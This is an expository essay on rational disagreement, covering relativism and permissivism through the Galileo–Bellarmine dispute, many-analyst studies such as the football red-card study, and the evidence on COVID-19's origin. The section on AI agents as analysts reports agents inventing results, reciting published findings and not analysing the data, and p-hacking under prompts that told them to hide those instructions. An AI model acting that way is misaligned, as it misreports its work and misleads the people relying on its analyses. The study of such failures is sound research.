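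Putting "according to my system" in front of every judgment also removes the disagreement. Boghossian notes in *Epistemic Relativism* that even someone who rejects a system can agree about what it permits. Bellarmine could accept that belief in the Earth's motion is justified according to Galileo's rules, much as an atheist can accept that the Bible forbids theft. The systems also can't all be equally correct. If one includes the rule that certain evidence justifies a belief and another includes the denial of that rule, the relativist has to count the denial as true, because relativism holds that no evidence justifies anything absolutely.

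Boghossian also rejects step 2. Everyone has to begin with some rules they haven't proved, because any proof would use rules. He concludes that people are entitled to rely on the rules they have, and that a circular defence of a rule is worthless only once they have good reason to doubt it. Meeting a rival system would give them such a reason if that system were coherent, had different basic rules and had an impressive record. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that this is enough, since people may be entitled to use a bad rule.

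Finally, Boghossian denies that Bellarmine had a rival system. Bellarmine used his eyes to read the Bible, expected it to contain the same words the next day, and used logic to work out what followed from them. He also trusted his eyes when he saw a half moon. If he let Scripture override sight for the heavens but not for things on the ground, Boghossian (2008), in *Replies to Wright, MacFarlane and Sosa*, thinks the distinction was arbitrary, since both are part of the same physical space. It would be more charitable to suppose that Bellarmine used the ordinary rules and thought he had ordinary evidence that God wrote the Bible.

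John MacFarlane, in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes*, replies that rules such as Observation are too imprecise to determine what to believe without further judgment. Someone has to decide which conditions are suitable for seeing, how many instances are enough for a generalisation, and which rule takes priority when two conflict. A person who accepts Revelation may decide these things differently without being incoherent.

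The history also makes Bellarmine's line look less arbitrary. Vanrie and Van Dyck explain that astronomers had known since antiquity that incompatible models could fit the same observations. Most sixteenth-century astronomers therefore doubted they could discover the true layout of the heavens, although nobody doubted that people could see the Moon. Bellarmine and Galileo both accepted observation and inspired readings of the Bible as sources of evidence. They disagreed about which governed this question, and the existing rules did not settle that because nobody had faced telescopic evidence before. Vanrie and Van Dyck conclude that the two men were equally rational.

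This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, but it also weakens Rorty's case, because the two men shared more standards than his talk of separate grids suggests. Both held that a demonstration would override the literal reading of Scripture. They disagreed about whether astronomers could ever produce one and, according to Vanrie and Van Dyck, about what would count as one. Galileo treated steady progress as a sign that a theory was getting closer to the truth, a new idea that Bellarmine was not obliged to accept. Still, they disagreed partly about what astronomers would go on to find, which is a factual question.

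### Four views of "Does the Earth move?"

People easily confuse permissivism with three other positions. A permissivist can say that the Earth either moves or doesn't, but that the evidence available in 1615 allowed more than one reasonable opinion. A relativist about justification also thinks there is one true answer, but holds that evidence supports an answer only relative to an epistemic system, and that no such system is correct in itself.

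Contextualism is a view about language. It holds that the same words can state different claims when different speakers use them. "It is raining", said in New York, and "It isn't raining", said in Chicago, can both be true because they are about different places. Once we know which place the speaker means, each claim is simply true or false.

Relativism about truth is stranger, because it involves only one claim. *Fear of Relativism* (Wright 2008) introduces it with a different treatment of the rain example, taken from the philosopher David Lewis. On this treatment, "It is raining" states the same complete claim wherever anyone says it, and that claim is true in New York and false in Chicago. Relativism about truth makes the claim's truth depend on the person assessing it instead of on where the speaker is. MacFarlane has developed this idea in the most detail. According to the Internet Encyclopedia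 of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism*, he applies it to claims such as "Galileo knows that the Earth revolves around the Sun", whose truth varies with the assessor's standards for knowledge. Applying it to "The Earth moves" would be much bolder.

Here is how the four views apply to Galileo, who thought that the Earth moves, and Bellarmine, who thought that it doesn't:

| View | Can both be right? | Has either made a mistake? | Could more evidence settle it? |
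|---|---|---|---|
| Permissivism | No | One has a false belief, but both may have reasoned well | Yes, if it is strong enough on every permitted standard |
| Relativism about justification | No | One has a false belief, but each may have reasoned well by his own system | Only for people whose systems count it as evidence |
| Relativism about truth | Yes, each by his own standards | Not by his own standards | Only relative to the standards of the person assessing it |
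| Contextualism | Yes, if they mean different things | Only in thinking that they disagree | It could settle each claim, but they need to explain what they mean first |

MacFarlane suggests a Bayesian account on which both men could have been justified. Bellarmine gave a very high prior to the literal truth of certain passages of Scripture, so he needed stronger evidence than Galileo did to accept that the Earth moves. If Galileo began at even odds that it moves and Bellarmine at 1 to 1,000, a discovery 100 times as probable on a moving Earth as on a stationary one would take Galileo to 99% but Bellarmine only to 9%. A discovery a million times as probable would take both to at least 99.9%. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured a small yearly shift in the apparent position of a nearby star. Observers on a moving Earth should see such a shift, but Tycho's model gave no reason to expect one. Enough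 evidence of this kind should persuade anyone whose prior for a moving Earth is above zero, and Bellarmine's willingness to reinterpret Scripture after a demonstration suggests that his was above zero.

A relativist about justification can't be so sure that the matter would end there. Someone might adopt a system in which no observation counts against Scripture. A permissivist can call that system unreasonable, but a relativist can only call it unreasonable according to other systems.

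Contextualism does fit some conversations about motion. Physicists describe motion relative to a frame of reference, so a surveyor who treats the ground as fixed and an astronomer who tracks the Earth around the Sun can both speak truly. If Galileo and Bellarmine had differed only in this way, their dispute would have been verbal. But Bellarmine was denying the same claim that Galileo made. He rejected the suggestion that the Bible merely describes how things look from the Earth. He wrote that a passenger on a departing ship sees the shore recede and knows that the ship is moving, but that nobody needs to make a similar correction for the Sun.

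### Faultless disagreement

Relativism about truth is most attractive for matters of taste. Suppose Ann believes that liquorice is delicious and Ben believes that it isn't. In *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), Max Kölbel calls a disagreement faultless when one person believes a claim, another believes its denial, and neither has made a mistake. He counts believing something untrue as a mistake, so if Ann and Ben's disagreement is faultless, "Liquorice is delicious" can't be simply true or false. Kölbel proposes that it is true from Ann's perspective and false from Ben's.

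A contextualist would say that Ann means only that she likes liquorice and Ben only that he doesn't. In that case neither is wrong, but they don't disagree either. Boghossian thinks relativists about truth have the same problem with moral claims. He argues that if I judge by my standards and you judge by yours, we disagree no more than if I described the weather in New York and you described it in Chicago. A relativist can reply that Ann can accept that it isn't raining where Ben is, but by her own standards has to count his belief about liquorice as untrue. It is still unclear whether this is enough for a real disagreement, since she also has to admit that he is right by his standards.

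Even if some disagreements about taste are faultless in Kölbel's sense, Galileo and Bellarmine's disagreement about whether the Earth moves wasn't. Plausibly, once we know how liquorice tastes to everyone, there is nothing more to find out about whether it is delicious. But the Earth's motion doesn't depend on anyone's reactions to it. It began long before anyone had standards, and it makes nearby stars appear to shift whatever the observer believes. Anyone who thinks that the Earth stood still for Bellarmine would have to explain how his standards could affect its motion.

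Some writers have defended claims of this sort. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that Boghossian's example is Bruno Latour, who denied that anyone could have died of tuberculosis before Robert Koch discovered the bacillus in 1882. Boghossian allows that people make some facts, such as those about money and presidents, by accepting certain ways of talking. It doesn't follow that they make all facts this way. People choose which descriptions of the world to use, often because they find them useful, but their choice doesn't determine whether the descriptions are true.

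A permissivist can call the dispute about the Earth faultless only in the sense that perhaps neither man reasoned badly. In Kölbel's sense, Bellarmine was at fault because his belief was false.

### Does relativism refute itself?

One objection to the claim that all truth is relative goes back to Plato's criticism of Protagoras. If the claim is absolutely true, at least one truth isn't relative, so the claim is false. If it is true only relative to the relativist's standards, people with other standards can ignore it.

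Boghossian agrees that relativism about all facts is incoherent but thinks this argument is too quick, because relativism might be true relative to a theory that everyone, including people who now reject it, would do well to accept. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that the dilemma returns at once, because the relativist must say whether that possibility is an absolute or a relative truth.

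Boghossian prefers an argument about dinosaurs. A relativist about all facts replaces "There have been dinosaurs" with "According to a theory that we accept, there have been dinosaurs". If it is an absolute fact that we accept the theory, not all facts are relative. If it isn't, our accepting the theory is a fact only according to some further theory of ours, and the relativist has to add this to the sentence about dinosaurs. The same question arises about the longer sentence, and so on without end, which results in an infinite claim that nobody could state or understand.

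Relativists' best answer is to stop claiming that everything is relative. MacFarlane's view of "knows" is about how one word works, and he can hold that it is absolutely true. A relativist about justification can likewise say that her view is simply true, and defend it with premises that her opponents accept. For example, people who dismiss Bellarmine's circular defence of Revelation should, by their own standards, worry about the circular defence of Observation. Such a relativist doesn't contradict herself, although Boghossian's other objections still apply to her. But this answer doesn't protect Bellarmine from being wrong, because if only knowledge or justification is relative, it is still absolutely true that the Earth moves.

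### Does permissivism collapse into relativism?

Permissivists can look like relativists about justification. Titelbaum and Kopec hold that, unless a body of evidence logically entails or rules out a claim, it often supports the claim only relative to a person's standards. Boghossian's relativist says almost the same thing. If Galileo's standards favour a moving Earth, Bellarmine's favour a stationary one, and rationality permits both, it isn't obvious how permissivists and relativists disagree.

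Permissivists reply that the standards vary but the facts about which standards are permissible do not. Boghossian illustrates this kind of view with table manners. Slurping noodles is rude in the West, while in Japan it can be rude not to slurp them. Both customs fall under a single rule that applies everywhere, which is to follow the local manners. Similarly, a permissivist can hold that everyone should update by Bayes' rule from a prior within certain limits, and that the limits are the same for everyone. The permissivist can then say, as a relativist can't, that someone who consults tea leaves about the planets is unreasonable even if their own standards recommend it.

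The reply shows that the two positions differ, but how much it excludes depends on the limits. Some permissivists accept no limits except the laws of probability. Titelbaum and Kopec acknowledge that, on this view, any evidence that neither entails nor refutes a claim will count for it under one permissible prior and against it under another. Titelbaum would accept this consequence rather than the alternatives he sees, though Kopec's reasons for permissivism don't commit him to it. MacFarlane notes that such a view supports its own version of the idea Boghossian was arguing against, that different ways of knowing the world are equally valid.

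Boghossian finds it extremely implausible that every prior is permissible, because the craziest beliefs could then be justified. He also thinks that anyone who accepts even one absolute rule of reasoning has given up the best reasons for relativism, which are that it is hard to see where such rules could come from or how anyone could know them. It is then hard to justify accepting Bayes' rule as the only absolute rule. These arguments give permissivists a good reason to impose stricter limits, as most people would on the million-to-one juror, but no reason to accept uniqueness.

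Boghossian is less sure what to say about moderate permissivism. He imagines that Marco and Paolo have the same evidence, which is strong enough for Marco to believe a claim but not for Paolo, who is more cautious. If both degrees of caution are permissible, it seems that Marco could rationally drop his belief just by becoming more cautious, without learning anything new. *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence* offers part of an answer. In Jackson and LaFore's terms, the evidence alone may permit Marco more than one attitude, even though the evidence and his standards together permit only one. So he can't rationally switch back and forth while his standards stay the same. He could still change his standards, though, and to answer that worry a permissivist needs something like Schoenfield's point that people have no reason to give up standards they expect to lead them to the truth.

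A relativist can also ask how anyone knows which standards are permissible. A permissivist who rules out tea leaves relies on her own standards to do so, just as Bellarmine relied on his, which is the same circularity as in step 2. This is a real difficulty, but a defender of uniqueness has it too, since she must use some standard to identify the only correct one. Using one's own standards to reach a conclusion also doesn't make the conclusion relative to them. Galileo needed his telescope to find Jupiter's moons, but they orbit Jupiter whether or not anyone has a telescope.

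Vanrie and Van Dyck think it matters little whether there are absolute facts about which ways of reasoning are rational, as long as more than one way can be rational. But they say that Bellarmine would have been irrational to disregard the telescope altogether. If that claim is true only relative to some standards, so is their conclusion that he and Galileo were equally rational, and a reader with other standards has no reason to accept it.

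## Twenty-nine research teams with one dataset

Researchers can get different answers from the same data even when they agree on standards of evidence, as Galileo and Bellarmine did not, because they have to choose how to analyze it. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, measured how much these choices matter. They gave 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, the same records and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones.

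The records covered 2,053 men who played in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in 2012–13, and the 3,147 referees they had met during their careers. Each of the 146,028 rows listed one player, one referee, the number of matches they had shared and the cards the player had received in those matches. Two people who didn't know the research question rated the players' skin tone from photographs, on a five-point scale.

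Each result is an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player with the darkest skin gets a red card divided by the odds for a player with the lightest. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The median estimate was 1.31, so if the lightest-skinned players got 4 red cards in every 1,000 matches, the darkest-skinned would get about 5. Estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect, meaning one so large that chance would produce it less than 5% of the time if skin tone made no difference. The other nine found no significant effect in either direction.

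Each estimate has a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of values that fit the data reasonably well under that team's method. An effect is significant if the interval leaves out 1. Five of the teams show how much the intervals matter:

| Team | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.49 to 1.60 | No |
| 10 | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.05 | Yes |
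| 6 | 1.28 | 0.77 to 2.13 | No |
| 30 | 1.28 | 1.04 to 1.57 | Yes |
| 27 | 2.93 | 0.11 to 78.66 | No |

Team 27 had the highest estimate, but its interval allows for almost any answer. A result that vague has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's credence. Teams 6 and 30 got the same estimate, but only one of them counts as having found an effect. Team 10 also counts as having found one, although its estimate was close to 1. Nineteen of the 29 estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.5, so the teams agreed more than the range or the 20-to-9 split suggests.

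### What the peer ratings explained

Before seeing the other teams' results, the analysts read descriptions of one another's methods and rated their suitability from 1 to 7. Teams whose methods never got a rating below 4 had a median odds ratio of 1.31, against 1.28 for the rest, and their estimates were no closer together. Later, analysts who knew a technique well checked each use of it for seven possible statistical problems. They had more confidence in the analyses with fewer problems, but neither their confidence nor the problems they found predicted the size of the estimate. The analysts judged some methods better than others, but their judgments did not show that weak methods had produced the unusual results. With only 29 teams, the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

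Expertise didn't explain much either. Of the nine most qualified teams, 78% found a significant effect, compared with 68% of the others, and the estimates were about equally scattered in both groups.

The team leaders' initial opinions correlated only weakly with their eventual estimates (0.14), but by the end of the project the correlation between their opinions and estimates had risen to 0.41. This looks more like people learning from their results than finding what they expected. Unlike Nora and Paul, the research teams mostly disagreed about what the data showed.

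### Two choices that change the result

One choice was whether to take a player's club into account. Suppose players at rough clubs get 6 red cards per 1,000 matches and players at calm clubs get 3, whatever their skin tone. If dark-skinned players play 60% of their matches for rough clubs and light-skinned players 40%, the dark-skinned players will average 4.8 cards and the light-skinned players 4.2. An analyst who ignores clubs will get an odds ratio of about 1.14, while one who compares players within the same club will get 1.

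That is a good reason to include the club, but there are also reasons to leave it out. The data listed only each player's club at the time of collection, while his red cards came from his whole career. Top clubs might also prefer players who avoid red cards. If referees treat dark-skinned players more harshly, those who still reach a top club may be unusually well behaved, and comparing them with their teammates would hide some of the bias. In a later reanalysis, including the club lowered the odds ratio by 0.12 on average.

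Another choice was how to deal with repetition. Each player appears in the data once for every referee he has met, and a hot temper can affect all of his rows, so they aren't independent evidence. Eight teams used clustered standard errors, which adjust the estimate's confidence interval but not the estimate itself. Fifteen modeled the individual tendencies of players, referees or both, which can change the estimate too. Both methods are standard. Their median estimates were similar, at 1.28 and 1.32, but only four of the eight teams found a significant effect, compared with twelve of the fifteen. The teams also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the method.

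Five teams did not account for repetition, which is harder to defend. One of them, Team 4, reported an odds ratio of 1.21 with an interval from 1.20 to 1.21. Team 14 got the same estimate with clustered standard errors, but its interval ran from 0.97 to 1.46.

### Did the teams answer the same question?

The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl blame most of the spread in results on the question, which, like the one about the number of planets, has more than one meaning. Read literally, it is only about whether darker-skinned players get more red cards, which a simple comparison can answer. Most teams took it to be about bias, so they tried to compare players who differed in skin tone but were alike in position, build and so on. Some looked for whatever best predicted red cards, and a few deliberately used unusual methods to add variety to the results.

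Most teams never stated which question they were trying to answer, so Auspurg and Brüderl couldn't sort them all by question. Instead, Auspurg and Brüderl chose the question about bias and ran 486 versions of the analysis, using different combinations of the controls and codings they considered reasonable. The median odds ratio was 1.28, and all 486 were above 1. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the 29 teams.

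Much of that reduction comes from excluding two teams. Without the two highest estimates, 2.88 and 2.93, the standard deviation among the other 27 teams is about 0.18. Among the ten teams that Auspurg and Brüderl are certain were asking about bias, it is 0.10. This suggests that sharing a question removes a little under half of the remaining spread. The further fall to 0.06 may be partly because the same two people chose all the options.

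The ambiguity also seems to matter less than they suggest. Some of their 486 analyses control only for the number of matches, which in effect answers the literal question, and these estimates fall within the same narrow range. Fixing the question brought the estimates closer together but didn't reduce disagreement about significance, since only 68% of the 486 estimates were significant, almost exactly the same share as among the teams.

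Auspurg and Brüderl add that results can agree and still be wrong. Controlling for an unrecorded factor with fairly weak links to skin tone and red cards, perhaps the exact number of minutes played, could make the effect non-significant. They think better data would probably show no racial bias. Silberzahn and colleagues had also warned that the data couldn't identify causes, and at the end of their project 78% of the analysts agreed that the relationship was positive and its cause unknown.

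The two sociologists don't reject studies of this kind. In a later paper, they recommend ways to design them, according to *New Publication*, a notice from Quantitative Social Research at their university.

### Brain scans and attitudes to immigration

Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, ran a larger test with 70 teams. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* reports that the teams received brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions involving risk. The teams had to say yes or no to nine hypotheses, each about whether activity in a particular brain region was significantly related to some feature of the task.

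According to *The Failure of Blobology*, 84% of the teams said yes to one hypothesis and 6% to some others, so the teams largely agreed about those. On five hypotheses, the share saying yes ranged from about 20% to 37%. The yes-or-no format probably exaggerates the disagreement, as it did with the red cards, because two teams with nearly identical results can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

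In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) had 161 researchers in 73 teams use the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect, with estimates ranging from large and negative to large and positive. Most participants had experience with data analysis, and 83% had taught it. Breznau and colleagues recorded each team's choices in designing its tests, but these explained very little of the variation in the estimates.

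Engzell (2023) objects in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that the teams were testing several hypotheses. The data contained two measures of immigration, or four if alternative sources are counted, and six measures of support for policies on matters such as pensions, healthcare and housing. Immigration might make people less willing to pay for unemployment benefits and more willing to pay for healthcare, so two teams could report opposite effects and both be right. Breznau and Rinke say in their *Reply to Engzell* (2023) that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science rather than find the best test of the hypothesis. In that situation, researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it.

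That is a fair defence of the study as a picture of how social scientists work, but it doesn't show that one precise question had many reasonable answers. Still, if the choice of measures were the main cause of the spread, we would expect to see its effect among the recorded choices, unless it mattered mostly in combination with others.

Questions that leave analysts a lot of freedom make good subjects for these projects, so the projects' results may not be typical. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes a project that avoided this problem by taking a stratified random sample of 100 published studies and having at least five analysts rework one claim from each. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports substantial agreement in a smaller project. In it, 38 groups analysed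 recordings of brain activity made with near-infrared light, and at least 80% of them agreed on five of seven hypotheses about the participants as a group.

### Judgment or mistake?

Differences between analysts' results show that the data permit several reasonable answers only if the differences come from defensible choices. A choice is defensible if the analyst has a good reason for it, unrelated to the result, and can stand by it after hearing the objections. A mistake, like the wrong sum in Christensen's restaurant, is something a person would take back as soon as someone pointed it out. One research team, for instance, mislabelled the referee's country as the country of the player's league.

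It isn't always clear whether a choice is a mistake or a reasonable alternative. Daniel Molden, one of the football analysts, argued that using a player's club or league was a major mistake, because 150 to 200 players in each league move every year and the data recorded only one club and league per player. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these variables to rerun their analyses without them, then let each team decide which version to submit. Molden and the organisers knew the same facts about transfers but disagreed about whether those facts left room for more than one reasonable choice, much as a defender of uniqueness and a permissivist might disagree about Nora's prior.

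An analyst can also make defensible choices for a bad reason. Someone who runs twenty respectable analyses and reports only the one with the desired result is p-hacking, which means choosing a method because of the answer it gives. The twenty-nine research teams had little incentive to do this, since they knew that every analysis would become public and that publication didn't depend on finding an effect.

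Some choices involve no judgment. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), six language models wrote code for the same analysis. Their programs put tied records in different orders, so they counted different records as first occurrences. If the order is arbitrary, none of the results is a considered answer, and it makes sense to check whether the order matters.

### AI agents as analysts

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had AI agents carry out almost 5,000 analyses of three datasets: the football data, an experiment on how AI tools affect programmers' speed, and a long-running survey of American voters. Each agent received an exact definition of the quantity to estimate, which largely removes the ambiguity that Auspurg and Brüderl complained about. The agents still reached different conclusions on all three datasets. For the voter survey, which the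 researchers used to study TV news and political views, the estimates ranged from negative to positive.

Many of the analyses were bad. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each and passed 3,303 of 4,946, rejecting the rest for faults such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity. The spread remained among those that passed. In early trials, some agents recited the published football result from memory instead of analysing the data, so the other two datasets are better tests.

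Bertran and colleagues also varied the prompt. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was probably true, or probably false, had only a modest effect, but telling it to search for the analysis that most favoured the hypothesis had a large one. The most insistent prompt also told the agent not to mention these instructions in its report. Compared with the most sceptical prompt, it raised the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis by 34 percentage points for the voter survey and 66 for the programming experiment. The auditor rejected 57% of the analyses from the most insistent prompt, compared with 23% from the neutral one, and excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the difference in support but did not eliminate it.

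The insistent prompt was an instruction to p-hack, so its effect isn't evidence of reasonable disagreement. It does show that an analysis can pass an audit even though the agent chose it for its result. A reader would need to see the prompt and the discarded analyses to know. (All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.)

It is hard to tell whether the agents' estimates spread exactly as widely as people's, because the football teams didn't all estimate the same quantity. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, followed the design of a study in which Albert Menkveld and colleagues asked 164 teams of finance researchers to test six hypotheses about a market. Gao and Xiao gave 150 agents running on two Claude models ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. These agents' estimates varied widely, but they used a narrower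 range of methods than the human teams. All 150 fitted a straight-line trend, while 58% of the human teams used a method based on relative changes that no agent tried. The agents' instructions may have encouraged this.

Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew about 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell about 4.6%. Both can be true, because the dollar value of trading can grow while fewer shares are traded if the price rises enough. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variation in the volume estimates, so most of the apparent disagreement came from an ambiguous question. Other differences are harder to attribute to ambiguity. One measure of market efficiency is based on the correlation between price changes and earlier ones. Agents that kept the plus or minus sign of this correlation found a fall of 0.6% a year, and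 those that ignored the sign found a rise of 1.6%.

Agreement among agents can also be misleading. When Gao and Xiao ran the same test with 35 agents built on OpenAI models, 34 of them chose to count shares. Their estimates of volume were much closer together as a result, even though the data were no more decisive than before.

Written reviews from other agents barely changed the spread among the Claude agents, although 42% of the Claude agents changed a measure afterwards. Showing them the five top-rated reports reduced the spread by 80 to 99% among agents that settled on the same kind of measure, but Gao and Xiao attribute this mostly to copying. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

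Gao and Xiao then had agents list the choices open to the researchers behind ten published papers, and had a separate agent judge each option before anyone calculated a result. Of 1,857 options, it rated 952 valid, 281 invalid and 624 questionable. In three of the ten papers, the main analysis depended on an option that the agent rated invalid. Gao and Xiao caution against treating these ratings as verdicts, because agents make mistakes and researchers can reasonably disagree about which alternatives deserve weight.

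## The origin of COVID-19

Unlike the football analysts, who all had the full set of records, people who study the origin of COVID-19 lack some of the most important ones because China hasn't released them. The first known patients fell ill in December 2019 in Wuhan, a city of about 12 million people. The virus, SARS-CoV-2, first infected a person in some particular way, so the question has one true answer, but scientists and governments still disagree about it.

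### The two main hypotheses

One hypothesis is that the virus passed to people from an animal, either directly from a bat or through another species. Scientists who favour this usually point to the Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals. The other is that somebody caught the virus during research, perhaps at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studies bat coronaviruses.

"Lab leak" can mean that a researcher caught a natural virus while collecting samples from bats, caught one in the laboratory, or caught a virus that colleagues had modified. Evidence that nobody modified the virus counts only against the third possibility. In WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), a group of scientific advisers therefore considered accidents and deliberate manipulation separately. They found no scientific evidence that favoured manipulation over changes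 that also happen in nature.

The best evidence for an animal origin comes from Wuhan's Huanan market. The city's health authorities identified 174 people whose symptoms began in 2019, and about a third of those with a known history had a link to the market. Even the patients without a known link tended to live near it. Hospitals close to the market may have supplied more of the data, which would exaggerate the pattern. In early 2020, Chinese scientists found the virus in 73 of 923 swabs from the market's surfaces, drains and equipment. Some swabs from the wildlife stalls contained a lot of viral material and DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus.

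None of this shows which way the virus travelled, since an infected person could have brought it to the market. All 457 animals that the scientists tested were negative, but WHO's list of them includes no raccoon dogs. After the first SARS epidemic, by contrast, 14 of 18 animals from a market in Guangdong tested positive for that virus. Nobody has found an animal that carried SARS-CoV-2 before people did.

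The first argument for a lab leak is the location of the outbreak. The closest known relatives of SARS-CoV-2 come from bats in Laos and the Chinese province of Yunnan, far from Wuhan, but Wuhan has one of the world's main centres of coronavirus research. In 2018 the Wuhan institute and the University of North Carolina applied for a grant, called DEFUSE, to collect new coronaviruses and add a furin cleavage site to them. A furin cleavage site is a short stretch of a virus's spike protein that a human enzyme can cut, which helps the virus infect cells in the airways. SARS-CoV-2 has this feature, which is absent from its known close relatives.

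The funder rejected the DEFUSE proposal, and more distant coronaviruses have similar sites that evolved naturally. The institute would also have needed a suitable virus to start from. The closest one it is known to have had, RaTG13, shares 96.1% of its genome with SARS-CoV-2. That leaves more than 1,000 differences in a genome of about 30,000 letters, far too many for RaTG13 to be the source. According to the newspaper Ara, Jonathan Pekar and his colleagues explain the distance from the bats by arguing that wildlife traders took infected animals hundreds of miles to city markets, as in the first SARS epidemic.

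### Who has concluded what

| Who | Which origin they favour | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, January 2025 | Research-related | Low |
| FBI and US Department of Energy | Laboratory | Low to moderate |
| Four other US intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Natural | Low in their 2021 assessment |
| WHO's advisory group, June 2025 | Natural, as the best supported hypothesis | Inconclusive without more data |
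| Good Judgment Project forecasters, 2024 | Natural | 75% |
| 168 scientists in a Global Catastrophic Risk Institute survey, 2024 | Natural | Similar to the forecasters |
| The White House, 2025 | Laboratory | Presented as the truth |

The account of the split among the agencies comes from a memo dated 17 January 2025, which the campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained through a lawsuit and described in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. Two agencies had changed their confidence in some of their judgments because of new reporting, but the government blacked out the agencies' names. The covering letter from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) shows that the CIA, the FBI and several other bodies withheld parts of the documents. The agencies also planned a panel of outside experts, but it isn't clear whether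 anyone ever set it up.

WHO's group wasn't unanimous either. Three members asked not to be listed as authors, and a fourth resigned two weeks before publication. Virologists who study how pandemics begin are much less divided than the agencies, according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026). In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing director of national intelligence, released nearly 400 more pages on the subject. The South Asian Herald reported that the agencies had not issued a new consensus.

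### What "low confidence" means

HealthDay's *CIA Now Backs Lab Leak Theory for COVID-19, But Confidence Remains Low* (2025) reports that the CIA assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, and added that both remained plausible. "More likely" means a probability above 50%. Fortune (2025) explained that "low confidence" suggests the evidence for that claim is deficient, inconclusive or contradictory.

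Suppose you draw five balls from a large bag and three are red. Your best estimate is that 60% of the balls in the bag are red, but you should have low confidence in it. Someone who has drawn 5,000 balls, 3,000 of them red, has the same estimate and can be highly confident. If each of you then draws five more balls and they are all black, your estimate drops to 30%, while theirs stays at almost exactly 60%.

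Low confidence therefore means that a little new evidence, or a second look at the old evidence, could change the conclusion. It doesn't mean that the conclusion is improbable, and it doesn't correspond to any particular percentage. An analyst who puts the probability of a leak at 55% and one who puts it at 45% will appear on opposite sides of the table above, though they barely disagree.

This makes the CIA's change of position less dramatic than it sounded. CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* reports that the change was not based on new intelligence. The Daily Mail nevertheless reported in a headline that the CIA now said COVID "DID" come from a Chinese lab. Fact-checkers at Science Feedback judged the headline a misrepresentation.

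### The Rootclaim debate

The Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf founded Rootclaim, a project that applies Bayes' rule to disputed questions, and offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions, including that COVID-19 came from a lab. Peter Miller, a programmer with no public profile, took the bet. He and Wilf argued for about 15 hours on video, with the biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin standing in for Wilf on genetics. The judges were Will van Treuren, who has a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician. Both decided for Miller. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives a long account of the debate.

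The most important disagreement was over the early cases at the Huanan market. Miller argued that a leaked virus could have turned up first anywhere in Wuhan, and that only about 1 resident in 10,000 worked at the market. If the virus came from the wildlife trade, though, the market was an obvious place for it to appear, because 7 of the 17 shops selling wild animals in Wuhan were there. He put the probability of the first known cases being at the market at 0.01% after a leak and 40% after a natural spillover, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4,000 in favour of a natural origin.

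Wilf thought people were likely to notice an outbreak at the market wherever the virus came from, because it was crowded and badly ventilated and the same vendors came back every day. Later in the pandemic, when China had almost eliminated the virus, several new outbreaks also began at markets, including a large one in Beijing that had no wild animal source. Miller answered that imported frozen fish had carried the virus to Beijing, and that in Wuhan it had spread through the market at an ordinary rate. The frozen fish explanation is possible, but a Chinese survey of refrigerated goods, cited by WHO's advisers, found the virus in only about 1 sample in 38,000. Wilf put the probability of early cases appearing at the market at 10% after a leak and 15% after a spillover, which makes the market cases almost worthless as evidence.

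A second item was the furin cleavage site, which consists largely of 12 extra letters in a row. The rest of the virus's genome differs from its nearest relative's mostly by scattered single letters. Deigin said one would expect such an insertion from scientists who had proposed adding these sites. Miller pointed out that natural viruses also gain insertions of that length and that no engineer had used this unusual site before, but he conceded that the insertion by itself favoured a leak.

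Here are the four men's figures for these two items, with the result of combining them from even odds:

| | Likelihood ratio of the market cases | Likelihood ratio of the insertion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilf | 1.5 for natural | 30 for a leak | 20 to 1 for a leak |
| van Treuren | 1,000 for natural | 25 for a leak | 40 to 1 for natural |
| Stansifer | 2,000 for natural | 20 for a leak | 100 to 1 for natural |
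| Miller | 4,000 for natural | 50 for a leak | 80 to 1 for natural |

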